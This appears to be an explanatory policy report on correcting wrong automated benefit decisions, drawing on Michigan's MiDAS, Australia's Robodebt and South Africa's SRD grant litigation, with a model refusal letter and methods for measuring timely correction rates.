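In a 2021 ruling, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the district court found that the questionnaires did not adequately inform people that they were suspected of fraud. The later notices of determination described the alleged overpayment well enough, but in the court's view they came too late, because the agency had already decided. Both forms carried the director's name under the words "authorized by", although the software had made the findings. An April 2016 state audit also concluded that the agency needed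 to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

#### What the 93 per cent covers

The 93 per cent error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from the agency's own review of only some of its cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the result when the total number of fraud flags stood at 53,633.

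The state auditor had published a different number, which is easily confused with the earlier one. Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). They did not uphold it in the other 92 per cent, but that figure covers only people who appealed, who probably had better cases than those who did not.

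The agency finished a wider review in August 2017 and reported that 85 per cent of 40,195 findings made by software alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much they helped. But an error rate of 44 per cent is far too high for accusations of fraud, and it shows that telling people in a notice that a person was involved gives them little assurance that the finding is correct.

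#### What the courts and the settlement did

The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases in August 2015, after staff told the director that it was finding fraud too often. A month later, the US Department of Labor warned her that fraud findings required a full investigation, including a chance to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make them. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. The department formally found a violation in November.

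The accused had mixed success in court. In the federal case, the appeals court held in 2023 that two supervisors were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. It gave weight to each plaintiff having received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money, but did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. Earlier, in *Bauserman*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people can claim damages when the state violates their right to due process and no other adequate remedy exists. The vote was 4 to 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The court assumed the allegations were true for the purpose of that ruling and did not decide whether they were.

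The state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017, Bridge Michigan reports, and settled *Bauserman* for $20 million in autumn 2022. By then, some of the accused had waited nine years. Compensation that late cannot prevent an eviction, so the tenant depends on what the first letter allows her to do.

### A model notice

The following letter shows how the office should have written its refusal to the tenant. The decision is still wrong, and the letter should be judged by whether it lets her discover that.

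> 13 May 2026. Case HB-2026-14382
>
> We have refused your application for housing benefit.
>
> We counted 2,150, the figure on your March payslip, as your usual monthly income. The limit is 1,800. Your other payslips show 1,400 for November, 1,550 for December, 1,300 for January, 1,450 for February and 1,350 for April. We did not use these to work out your usual income. If your usual income is 1,800 or less, you meet the income condition.
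>
> A computer model estimated your income from your payslips and recommended refusal. Benefits approver 4417 made the decision on 12 May. You can ask us for a one-page record of how we made it, including the documents the approver opened.
>
> If you think we are wrong, you have until Friday 12 June 2026 to ask for a free review. You do not need a form, a lawyer or new documents. You only need to tell us what is wrong, for example "March was not a normal month". You can call 555 0142, return the slip below in the prepaid envelope, come to the counter at 14 Market Street, or use your online account. Someone who did not take part in this decision will review it. If you still disagree, you can appeal to an independent tribunal.
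>
> We do not normally pay housing benefit during a review. If you are behind with your rent or your landlord has threatened to evict you, call us now and ask for a provisional payment. If the review shows that you qualify, we will pay you from the date you applied.
>
> The Tenants' Advice Centre at 3 Station Road can help you for free. A friend or adviser can ask for the review on your behalf, and we can provide an interpreter.

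The letter gives the outcome first, in a sentence that nobody can mistake for a request for more documents. It then lists the income figures with their sources, so that the tenant can compare them with her own payslips. An office may dislike admitting that it did not use five of those payslips. But if the admission looks embarrassing, the refusal probably needs another look, and an approver who has to read it before the letter goes out has one more chance to notice the problem.

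The paragraph on the model is short because the tenant needs to know what the model did in her case, which was to estimate her income. An explanation of how it was trained can go on the website. Caputo warns that disclosure duties can pile up until government becomes harder to follow, citing a US air-quality rule with a 200-page preamble where the law required a concise statement. A benefit letter with four pages about machine learning would be hard to follow for the same reason.

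Identifying the approver by number is honest only if that person made the decision. The software should take the number from the decision log, and if nobody opened the file, the letter has to say that the system decided. In Michigan, a printed name led people to believe that an official had made the decision when none had.

If the letter said "within 30 days", the tenant would have to work out when the period began. If she counted from 15 May, when the letter reached her, she would get a deadline of 14 June, which is two days too late. The office can calculate the date more reliably than she can, and if the law leaves any doubt, the office should print the later date and honour it.

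The telephone, the slip and the counter are for people like Broe. An office should also send refusals on paper to everyone who has not recently opened a message in their online account. The telephone number must reach someone who can register a review. In Michigan, the agency did not transfer claimants who called the collections team with questions about appeals, so they had to hang up and dial another number.

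Someone who has just lost her rent money will look for the paragraph on payments before she thinks about procedure. The sentence about provisional payments belongs in the letter only if the office makes them. If the office has stopped a tenant's existing benefit, her letter needs different wording that tells her whether payments continue during the review and whether she might have to repay them.

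### Whether clearer notices help

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a letter like this one gets more wrong refusals corrected. The nearest good evidence concerns people who had not claimed money they were entitled to. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, worked with the US tax authority to send different letters to 35,050 people who had ignored an earlier notice about a tax credit. More people claimed when the letter was simpler or showed the amount more prominently. Wording meant to reduce the stigma of claiming made no difference. The trial shows that layout and length can matter a great deal, but its participants only had to accept an offer, while the tenant has to contradict an official.

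Explanations can also work against the tenant. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, gave Dutch participants scenarios about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm's decision increased trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, although the effects varied between the scenarios. Greater trust is welcome when the decision is right, but a fluent explanation of a wrong refusal may persuade her to give up. The letter therefore sets out figures she can check for herself.

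The ICO expects clear information to reduce unnecessary challenges. That is plausible, but it means an office cannot judge a new letter by the number of appeals. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 refusals a year are wrong, and with the old letter 5 per cent of people appeal, whether their refusal is right or wrong. The office receives 500 appeals, only 40 of them from people it wrongly refused. With the new letter, 3 per cent of those rightly refused and 28 per cent of those wrongly refused appeal. The total is still 500, but 224 now come from people wrongly refused.

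An office could find out which of these it has by randomly sending each person one of the two letters for a few months and having auditors re-examine a sample of refusals from each group, including those nobody appealed. Before that, it can show the draft to 20 tenants and ask each of them which income figure decided the case, where it came from, and what they would do and by what date. The letter is not ready if several of them cannot answer.

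## Handling the appeal and putting the decision right

With the clearer letter, the fictional office receives 500 appeals a year, 224 of them from tenants it wrongly refused. Those 224 tenants get their money only if someone rechecks the facts, has the power to change the result, and makes sure the payment goes out. Most tenants affected by the same mistake never appeal, so the office also has to look for them.

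### From the telephone call to the payment

The tenant calls on Wednesday 3 June and says that March was not a normal month. The person who takes the call registers a request for review, gives her a reference number and tells her when to expect a decision. She does not have to use the word "appeal" or name the right she is using. The ICO points out that people who challenge an automated decision may be making representations, asking for human intervention and contesting the result at once, so a form that makes them choose one would hinder them.

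| Stage | What the office does | Its own time limit | The tenant's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Registers the appeal; suspends debt collection and deletion of the log | Same day | 3 June |
| Triage | Asks about rent arrears and eviction | Next working day | 4 June: no threat of eviction |
| Fresh look | Reviews all the evidence and talks to the tenant | Within the limit for the outcome | 22 June: call about the March wage |
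| Outcome | Sends the decision with reasons | 3 working days after receipt if urgent, otherwise 15 | 24 June: granted |
| Correction | Pays the money and corrects shared records | 5 working days after the outcome | 1 July |
| Search | Looks for others affected by the same fault | Starts with the outcome | Refusals based on someone's best month |

Triage means sorting appeals by urgency. A tenant whose landlord has a court date next week should come before one who has savings to cover the rent. The office should not sort appeals by the model's score, because a high score could put a tenant at the back of the queue when that score is what she disputes.

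The review officer, who took no part in the refusal, starts with the application, the six payslips and what the tenant said on the phone. He writes down the income figure he would use before he looks at the approver's figure or the model's. On 22 June he calls the tenant and learns that her March wage included a one-off holiday payment. He averages the six months, gets 1,533 and grants the claim. If he had confirmed the refusal, his letter would have had to answer her point about March and give the deadline for going to the tribunal.

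### Checking the procedure and deciding the case again

A reviewer can check how the office reached its decision or decide the case again. A procedural check covers matters such as whether the approver had delegated authority, applied the right income limit and recorded a reason. A fresh decision starts by establishing what the tenant earns. South African lawyers call this kind of review an appeal in the wide sense. In *WCF Hardware Distributors (Pty) Ltd v CSARS* (2026), a customs case, the Gauteng High Court described it as a complete rehearing and new determination on the merits, with or without additional evidence.

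The tenant's refusal would mostly pass a procedural check. Approver 4417 held the necessary authority, entered an income figure before seeing the recommendation, used the correct limit and gave a reason. A careful checker might object that the approver opened only one of the six payslips. But if she had opened them all and still typed 2,150, the refusal would have been just as wrong even though she had followed the procedure.

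Checking the procedure is even less useful when the input data are wrong. Suppose an employer reports a colleague's wages under the tenant's tax number. The tax database shows 2,150 for every month, the model uses that figure, and the approver confirms it in the database. A reviewer who checks the refusal against the database will find no discrepancy, because the model and the approver used the same source. The tenant's bank statements would reveal the mistake within minutes. The reviewer therefore needs access to evidence outside the original record and the authority to prefer it.

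A fresh decision takes longer than repeating the approvers' 12-minute check. If reviewers repeated that check and again noticed 38.5 per cent of errors, they would correct 86 of the 224 wrong refusals. That figure is probably too high, since approvers have already missed these errors once. Suppose instead that a one-hour review with a telephone call finds 80 per cent, or 179. Across all 500 appeals, the longer review takes 400 more hours and corrects 93 more refusals, or a little over four hours for each extra correction. The office could test the 80 per cent assumption by having a specialist re-examine a sample of its reviews.

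Procedural checks are still useful because they can show that a temporary worker without authority signed 420 refusals, which rereading payslips would not reveal. But many courts review only whether a decision was lawful, and usually send an unlawful one back to the office that made it. If the internal review is limited in the same way, a tribunal may be the first body to look at what the tenant earned.

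A reviewer making a fresh decision can also find something that counts against her, such as savings she did not declare. He should tell her about it and let her answer before he relies on it, because otherwise her appeal would lead to a second decision made without hearing her.

### South Africa's appeals without new evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows the risk of an appeal that only repeats the original check. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month to about 8.5 million people, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, and the income limit is 624 rand a month.

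The South African Social Security Agency checks each applicant against government databases, including those for tax and unemployment insurance, and asks the bank how much money came into the applicant's account that month. The bank check does not show why the money came in. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, the system wrongly treated some deposits as income, including temporary loans and money received on someone else's behalf.

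An unemployed woman might receive 700 rand from a neighbour to buy medicine for the neighbour's mother. The bank check would find 700 rand, which is above the 624 rand limit, and the agency would refuse her the grant. She could prove her case with the neighbour's message and the pharmacy receipt. But since August 2021, the rules had barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, and they could appeal only online. The agency would rely on what she had entered in her application, so her appeal would probably fail for the same reason.

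Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged these rules in the High Court in Pretoria, where the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. On 23 January 2025, Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, declared the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. He changed the rule to say that applicants "may", rather than "may not", rely on new evidence.

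Twala also struck down the bank and database checks and the rule that people could apply only online. He held that income means money someone receives regularly from work, business or investments, so the 700 rand would not count. This part of the ruling would help far more people than the right to submit evidence, because it prevents the mistake even for those who never appeal. Both sides accepted that each month between 10 and 15 per cent of successful applicants did not receive their money, so an office should not count a case as corrected when it sends the letter.

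*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at the next hearing, the campaigners' lawyers said the database checks wrongly excluded 33 per cent of applicants and the agency rejected 99 per cent of appeals. Both figures come from one side of the case. The first is close to a 2021 research estimate quoted in the High Court judgment. That estimate was 35 per cent and assumed that the unemployment data were one to two years old. When appellants cannot submit new evidence, the rejection rate shows very little about whether they qualified. It would be reassuring if reviewers had looked at new evidence and found almost every refusal correct.

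According to Damons (2025), in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*, Twala himself allowed the government to appeal because the case was complex and serious. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The agency's counsel told the judges that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automated processing with human work would cause "administrative paralysis". He acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. That works only if the appeal process accepts the evidence needed for the correction, and the government had conceded in the High Court that the process was weak on this point.

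The Treasury estimated that the changes the campaigners sought could cost between 93 and 139 billion rand a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. That is a serious objection to a larger grant. It is a weak objection to letting someone submit a pharmacy receipt, because the extra money spent would go to people who already qualify.

The court reserved judgment, and the Department of Social Development later told a parliamentary committee that it was still waiting for the ruling, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports the Institute for Economic Justice's complaint that the government appealed instead of carrying out the High Court's orders. More than a year and a half after winning in the High Court, the campaigners still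 could not tell applicants when the appeal rules would change.

### Paying the rent in the meantime

Two decisions of the US Supreme Court set out the main arguments about what an authority owes someone while a dispute over benefits continues.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York City had violated welfare recipients' constitutional right to due process by stopping their payments before holding a hearing. Recipients could object in writing beforehand, but could appear in person only after the payments had ended. The Court reasoned that someone who qualifies for welfare and loses it during a dispute may lose "the very means by which to live", and then has to look for food and shelter when she should be preparing her case.

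The hearing could be less formal than a trial, but the city had to tell people its reasons, let them speak and question witnesses against them, and allow them to bring a lawyer. The person deciding had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the decision under review. Justice Black dissented. He expected governments to pay many people who did not qualify and could never repay the money, and to respond by investigating new applicants for longer before granting anything.

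In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court reached the opposite result for disability insurance. George Eldridge had answered a questionnaire and objected in writing before the authorities stopped his payments, but he did not get a hearing first. To decide whether he should have had one, the Court weighed three factors:

1. How important the private interest at stake is.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to take it away wrongly, and how much an additional safeguard would help.
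3. What the government's interest is, including the cost and work the safeguard would involve.

The Court thought Eldridge's interest less urgent than a welfare recipient's, because disability insurance did not depend on financial need. It expected medical reports to be more reliable than disputed accounts of people's circumstances in welfare cases, and it gave weight to the cost of extra hearings. Eldridge could have a full hearing later and receive back payments if he won, but those payments could not undo what his family had already suffered. Justice Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, pointed out in dissent that the family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and slept in one bed.

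If the housing-benefit office wants to stop a tenant's benefit, all three factors favour hearing her first. The benefit depends on need, and she may lose her home without it. Eight per cent of the office's refusals are wrong, often because of confusion over irregular wages that a short conversation could clear up. Hearing her takes an hour of an official's time and delays any saving by a few weeks. The office should tell her its figures, let her answer by telephone or in person, and continue paying until someone new to the case has decided.

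The tenant in the main example is in a weaker position because she has never received the benefit. The Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection as existing recipients. She needs rent money just as much, but nobody has yet established that she qualifies, so paying her during the appeal is riskier for the city.

If the benefit is 400 a month, each review takes a month, and the office pays all 500 appellants while they wait, it spends 200,000. Of that, 89,600 goes to the 224 people who qualify and were owed the money anyway, and 110,400 goes to the 276 who do not. If the office recovers 30 per cent of the 110,400, it loses 77,280, or 345 for each qualifying tenant who would otherwise have gone a month without the benefit.

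If reviews take three months, the loss triples to 231,840. Paying during the appeal therefore gives the office a reason to decide quickly, while withholding payment makes the tenant bear the cost of delay.

The offer of payment could also attract appeals from people who know they do not qualify. If 1,000 of them appealed instead of 276, the one-month loss would rise to 280,000. Limiting provisional payments to tenants who are behind with their rent or threatened with eviction would keep the cost down and direct the money to those whom a delay would harm most. The office could still refuse provisional payment when the appeal would not change the outcome even if everything in it were true.

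If a tenant's payments continue during her appeal and she loses, she has to repay them. US food assistance rules treat households that request a hearing in time the same way. The risk of debt may deter someone with a good case, especially since the amount grows with every week the office takes to decide. The office should tell her about this risk before she accepts the payments, and could agree not to reclaim anything it paid after its own deadline for deciding.

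### How quickly an authority has to answer

The ICO's draft guidance gives organisations one month from receipt to act on a challenge to a solely automated decision. If the request is complex or the person has made several, organisations can take two more months, but they have to tell them within the first month and explain why. The tenant's request of 3 June would normally require action by 3 July, but an extension could move that to 3 September, when she could owe three months' rent.

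In the United States, Vought requires "timely human review" and a chance to appeal for people affected by high-impact AI, but only "when appropriate" and with no set deadline. Agencies may adapt an existing appeal process, as long as it does not burden people unnecessarily. This saves them from building a second system, but if the existing process is slow, appeals involving AI will be slow too. Agencies have to document how they meet the requirement and be ready to report on it, for instance in their annual inventories of AI uses, but an entry confirming that an appeal process exists would not show how long people wait.

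Under rules added to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act in 2023, an authority may generally automate a decision only if the person affected can ask for it to be reconsidered. An official who can reverse the decision must handle that request. Decisions that give people everything they asked for can be exempt.

The British and Finnish rules apply to automated decisions, so they may not cover the tenant if an approver signed her decision. Ordinary rules on benefit appeals would still apply. The city can also set its own limits for everyone, such as the 3 and 15 working days in the table. These are more useful to her than the British maximum because they take account of her rent. Missing a limit should have a consequence, such as the office starting provisional payments without waiting for her to ask.

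### Robodebt and the rulings that changed nothing

The false debt of 2,600 in the opening example came from a simplified version of Robodebt, a system the Australian government tested in 2015 and expanded in 2016. Robodebt compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly earnings people had reported when they claimed welfare. If the totals differed, it sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or explain their income, sometimes from several years earlier.

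If people did not answer, or no longer had their payslips, the government usually spread their yearly income evenly across the fortnights, although the law based benefits on what they had earned in each one. It then demanded repayment, and sometimes took people's tax refunds, without having established that they owed the money, which in effect left them to disprove the debts.

Tribunal members identified the problem early. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held that a person's average income did not prove what they had earned in any particular fortnight, and that without better evidence the government had no debt to collect. He decided several more cases the same way that year, and other members also rejected averaging.

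These fresh decisions by independent people helped the individuals who had appealed, but they did not stop the scheme. Decisions at the tribunal's first level did not bind the government in other cases, and the tribunal did not normally publish them, so a welfare lawyer in one city might not know that a client in another had won on the same point. The government could have appealed to the second level, which published its decisions, but it did not seek a ruling there on whether averaging was lawful. It accepted each loss and kept sending letters based on the same calculation.

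Carney's rulings could have been wrong, and some other tribunal members did uphold averaged debts. That was a reason for the government to ask a higher body to settle the question, but it did not. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, brought a case in the Federal Court. In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded that her debt was invalid.

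When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million of it. The settlement added 112 million in compensation to the refunds. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another 475 million, subject to the court's approval.

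A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal". By the commission's figures, the scheme had cost the government about 565 million dollars more than it saved, not counting later compensation. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, and whose cases a refund could not put right.

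### When one appeal concerns everyone

After the tenant wins, the office has to decide whether her case was unusual. The decision log contains every applicant's monthly wages, so the model team can search for all refusals in which the office counted the applicant's best month even though their average monthly wage was below the limit.

On the earlier figures, the best-month rule causes about 554 of the year's 800 wrong refusals. If 28 per cent of those tenants appeal, 155 have a chance of correction and the other 399 do not. The search could find nearly all of the 399. An official should check their files and backdate payments to the date of application for those who qualify, even if their appeal deadline has passed. Asking them to appeal first would make them do work the office has already done.

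Some faults are harder to search for because they look normal in the log. If an employer reported wages under the wrong tax number, for example, the office would have to ask the employer which other employees were affected.

One correction and one search do not stop the model from repeating the mistake. The office needs a rule that repeated appeals on the same ground trigger a review of the whole system. For example, the rule could require the programme director to have someone outside the model team examine the system within two weeks of a third appeal on the same ground in 30 days. With 155 best-month appeals a year, or about three a week, the rule would trigger a review almost at once.

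The grounds of appeal have to be specific. "Income wrong" would trigger the rule constantly, while "office used highest month as usual income" gives a reviewer something to test. Some alarms will be false, because three people can make the same mistaken complaint. The office loses a few hours to a false alarm, but if it left a real error alone for 13 weeks, about 140 more tenants would be wrongly refused.

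The office should record the grounds for appeals as well as how often they succeed. The ICO sensibly recommends monitoring the outcomes of reviews, because frequently changed decisions may indicate a fault in the system. In South Africa, however, this would not have revealed the problem. If 99 per cent of appeals fail because reviewers repeat the faulty check, counting only successful appeals will rarely reveal the fault. If a thousand unsuccessful appellants all say that a deposit was a loan, the office should check how the system treats loans.

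When a tribunal rules against the method itself, other people should not have to win the same ruling again. If it holds that the office may not treat someone's best month as her usual income, the office should have a short, fixed time to apply the ruling to everyone or ask a higher court to overturn it. In the meantime, the office should suspend refusals based on that method. It should also publish the ruling without the tenant's name so that advisers can use it in other cases. This rule would have stopped the Australian government from paying off individuals who won their appeals while it went on averaging other people's incomes.

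Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a related case for impartial reviews with published timelines and remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". He is concerned with whether people accept the authority of those who use AI to govern them, and he thinks accuracy alone cannot secure that acceptance. The housing-benefit office also has a simpler reason to correct the best-month rule, since doing so once takes less work than reviewing 155 appeals about it every year and also helps the tenants who would never have called.

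## Measuring whether wrong decisions are corrected in time

How well an office seems to correct its mistakes depends on whom it counts and on when it starts and stops measuring the time taken. The housing-benefit office could accurately report that it pays 60 per cent of successful appellants on time, even if nine in ten of the tenants it wrongly refused had not been paid by the same deadline, because most of those tenants never appealed and so were not counted.

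### Where the clock starts and stops

Depending on which dates the office picks, the tenant's case took anything from two days to 50.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Review officer has all the facts, 22 June | Appeal decided, 24 June | 2 days |
| Appeal filed, 3 June | Appeal decided, 24 June | 21 days |
| Appeal filed, 3 June | Correction in effect, 1 July | 28 days |
| Notice received, 15 May | Correction in effect, 1 July | 47 days |
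| Decision, 12 May | Correction in effect, 1 July | 50 days |

The 21 days from appeal to outcome fairly measure the review officer's work, since he cannot influence how soon she calls or how quickly the bank pays. But she went without the money for 50 days, from the refusal until the payment, so that period better measures how the mistake affected her. An office that wants to include people who never appeal has to count from the decision or the notice, because these people have no filing date.

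Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation for victims of the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, measures the time an advisory committee spends on an objection from the date the file is complete to the date the committee gives its advice. The average was 21 weeks in late 2025, down from 28 weeks in 2024. These figures exclude the time taken to assemble the file and the time the authority needed to decide after receiving the advice.

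Review times can also mislead when they are reported in different units. In Britain, claimants must go through an internal review, called mandatory reconsideration, before they can appeal a benefit decision to a tribunal. For Attendance Allowance, a benefit for disabled pensioners, this review took 29.4 working days on average, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. For Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for adults of working age, the median for new claims in April 2026 was 43 calendar days, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). Because 29.4 working days are about 41 calendar days, the two figures are closer than they look. One is also a mean and the other a median, so readers can't tell from them which benefit's reviews are faster.

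A mean or median also hides the longest waits. DWP's *The journey time distributions of Personal Independence Payment (PIP) new claims* shows the spread of waiting times, though for first decisions rather than reviews. The department cleared just over half of 766,900 claims within 75 working days, while 88,900 people waited more than six months.

### When the legal deadline is too late for the rent

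A correction can have both a legal deadline, which is the last day the authority can act without breaking a rule, and a harm deadline, which is the last day a correction still prevents the damage.

In the United States, federal rules ordinarily give states 90 days from a hearing request to take final action in a case about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The rules require corrective payments to be prompt but set no deadline for them. For food assistance, states have 60 days to hold the hearing and decide, then ten more to pay any increase in benefits. The payment deadline makes the food-assistance rules better in this respect, but the total can still reach 70 days, and a family that cannot buy food needs help much sooner than that.

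The tenant's rent is due on the first of each month. The office wrongly refused her on 12 May, which first left her short on 1 June. She appealed on 3 June, so no review could have corrected the mistake in time for June's rent. The office met its own time limits, but her money arrived on 1 July, in time for July's rent and a month late for June's.

Losing the flat is worse than paying rent a month late, and the law often determines when a landlord can evict. In Germany, a landlord can generally end a tenancy without notice once the tenant has missed two months' rent in a row. In England, the threshold for mandatory eviction over arrears rose from two months' rent to three in May 2026. A city could use the local threshold as a common harm deadline and record an earlier one if a tenant says during triage that her landlord has already gone to court. The harm deadline for a student visa is the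 start of term, and for home care it may be the day someone leaves hospital.

Suppose the office sets its limit at eight weeks from the decision. A tenant will have missed at most two rent payments by then.

### Three shares multiplied

The timely correction rate is the share of all wrong decisions, appealed or not, that the office corrects within a stated time. Suppose the results for the first full year with the clearer letter are somewhat worse than the office estimated. Of the 800 wrongly refused tenants, 200 appeal. Reviewers correct 140 of these 200 refusals, and 84 of the 140 tenants receive their money within eight weeks.

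For corrections that come through appeals, the rate is the product of three shares:

share of wrong decisions appealed × share of those appeals that succeed × share of those successes corrected in time

= 200/800 × 140/200 × 84/140

= 0.25 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.105

Of the 800 tenants the office wrongly refused, 84 got their money in time, 56 were paid late, 60 lost appeals they should have won, and 600 never appealed. The office can therefore report that 60 per cent of its corrections were on time, although only 10.5 per cent of the tenants it wrongly refused were paid in time. Under a stricter harm deadline, such as the date a second rent payment fell due, the second figure would fall to about 6 per cent if only 50 of the 800 had their money before then.

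Multiplying the shares shows which improvement would raise the rate most. Paying all 140 successful appellants in time would raise it to 17.5 per cent, the most that faster handling of these appeals could achieve. If reviewers corrected 90 rather than 70 per cent of the wrong refusals that reached them, the rate would be 13.5 per cent. If twice as many wrongly refused tenants appealed and the other shares stayed the same, it would be 21 per cent.

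The office also has to count corrections it makes without an appeal. If a search for best-month errors found 300 of the 600 tenants who never appealed, and the office paid them all within eight weeks of their refusals, the rate would be 384 out of 800, or 48 per cent. The office would have to run the search at least monthly, because a yearly search would find most of these tenants long after the eight-week limit.

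The rate can also fall when outcomes for tenants improve. If the office corrected the best-month rule in the model, only 246 wrong refusals a year would reach tenants. The remaining errors would probably be harder to spot, and the rate might drop to 8 per cent. But about 226 tenants would then go without a timely correction, down from 716. The office should therefore publish the number of tenants who go without a timely correction next to the rate.

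### Estimating the errors nobody appealed

The office knows how many refusals it corrected, but it can only estimate how many were wrong. If people appealed 500 of 10,000 refusals and 140 appeals succeeded, wrong refusals may remain among the 360 that reviewers upheld and the 9,500 that nobody appealed.

Specialists can decide all 360 cases again, at about an hour each. For the 9,500, the office needs a random sample. After the appeal deadlines have passed, someone outside the benefits team draws 400 case numbers by computer. The specialists then establish each applicant's income from the evidence and call the applicant if something is unclear. They should not see the original outcome, and the office should mix in some granted applications, because someone who knows that every file is a refusal may look for reasons to refuse.

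Suppose they find 25 wrong refusals among the 400, or 6.25 per cent. At that rate, there would be an estimated 594 among all 9,500. Another sample of 400 would probably contain a few more or fewer, so the office should add a 95 per cent confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of 100 such samples. Wilson's method, which works well for small shares, gives 4.3 to 9.1 per cent, or between about 405 and 860 wrong refusals.

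The timely correction rate is also uncertain. There were 84 timely corrections, but the total number of wrong refusals, including the 200 that tenants appealed, could plausibly be anywhere from 605 to 1,060, which puts the rate between about 8 and 14 per cent. Checking 1,600 files, with the same share of errors, would narrow the range to between 9 and 12 per cent, but the extra 1,200 hours would be better spent on reviewing appeals. Even with the wider range, it is clear that the office corrects only a small minority of its wrong refusals in time, though it could not tell whether the rate had improved from 10 per cent one year to 11 per cent the next.

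The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling. If the specialists overlook a fifth of the errors, the 25 they found should have been about 31, and a larger sample would not correct this. Having two specialists decide some of the files separately would show how often they disagree. If they find a wrong refusal, the office has to pay that tenant, even though the files were reviewed for statistical purposes.

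### What an overturn rate can hide

Counting successful appeals takes much less work. In the fictional office, 140 of 500 appeals succeed, an overturn rate of 28 per cent, although only 8 per cent of all refusals are wrong. The overturn rate is higher because tenants with a good case are more likely to appeal.

The gap between how often people appeal and how often appeals succeed can be much larger. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare in the United States, often require approval before treatment. In 2024 they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organisation KFF, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these denials, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those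 appealed.

Multiplying the two percentages shows that insurers reversed about 9.3 per cent of all denials. The share of denials that were wrong is probably between 9.3 per cent, if all the denials that stood were correct, and 81 per cent, if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. Appeal statistics cannot show where in that range it falls. Even 9.3 per cent may be too high, because it counts every reversal as a corrected mistake, and KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked a necessary document.

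A high overturn rate may also result from a good appeal process. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analyses figures for 2025, the first that insurers had to post on their own websites. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed standard denials, and Medicaid insurers 47 per cent. In Medicare Advantage, but not in Medicaid, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes Medicare Advantage insurers review first appeals more carefully. If so, Medicaid's 47 per cent would be the more worrying figure. The newer Medicare Advantage figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so the fall from 80.7 to 67 per cent is not evidence of better first decisions.

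The way a tribunal hears a case also matters. In Northern Ireland, 58.2 per cent of benefit appeals with an oral hearing succeeded in the year to March 2026. Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics* says that people have a better chance of winning with an oral hearing than without one. The tribunal may learn something in conversation that is not in the papers, but people with strong cases may also be more willing to attend.

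DWP follows PIP claimants from the first decision onwards, which avoids some of these problems. Between 2021 and 2025, it made 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment. Of these decisions, claimants asked DWP to reconsider 20 per cent and went on to appeal 7 per cent. DWP conceded 19 per cent of those appeals before the hearing. Tribunals overturned 65 per cent of the decisions they heard, or 3 per cent of all the initial decisions. Both percentages count the same overturned decisions against different totals, and neither is an error rate. DWP warns that the 3 per cent will rise because some people with recent decisions have yet to appeal or are waiting for a hearing.

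An office can learn more from its overturned decisions if reviewers record why they changed each one. The most useful thing to record is whether the evidence was already in the file. In the tenant's case, the refusal was wrong on the day the office made it, because the payslips it already had were enough to show that she qualified. It would be a mistake to record her case as "new evidence" just because she explained her March wage on the telephone.

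### People who are still waiting

Suppose ten people appeal on the same day. Five appeals close on days 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the other five are still open on day 60. The closed cases took 30 days on average, and an office could publish that figure while half the people were still waiting. Even if the office closed all five remaining appeals on day 61, the average for all ten would be 45.5 days.

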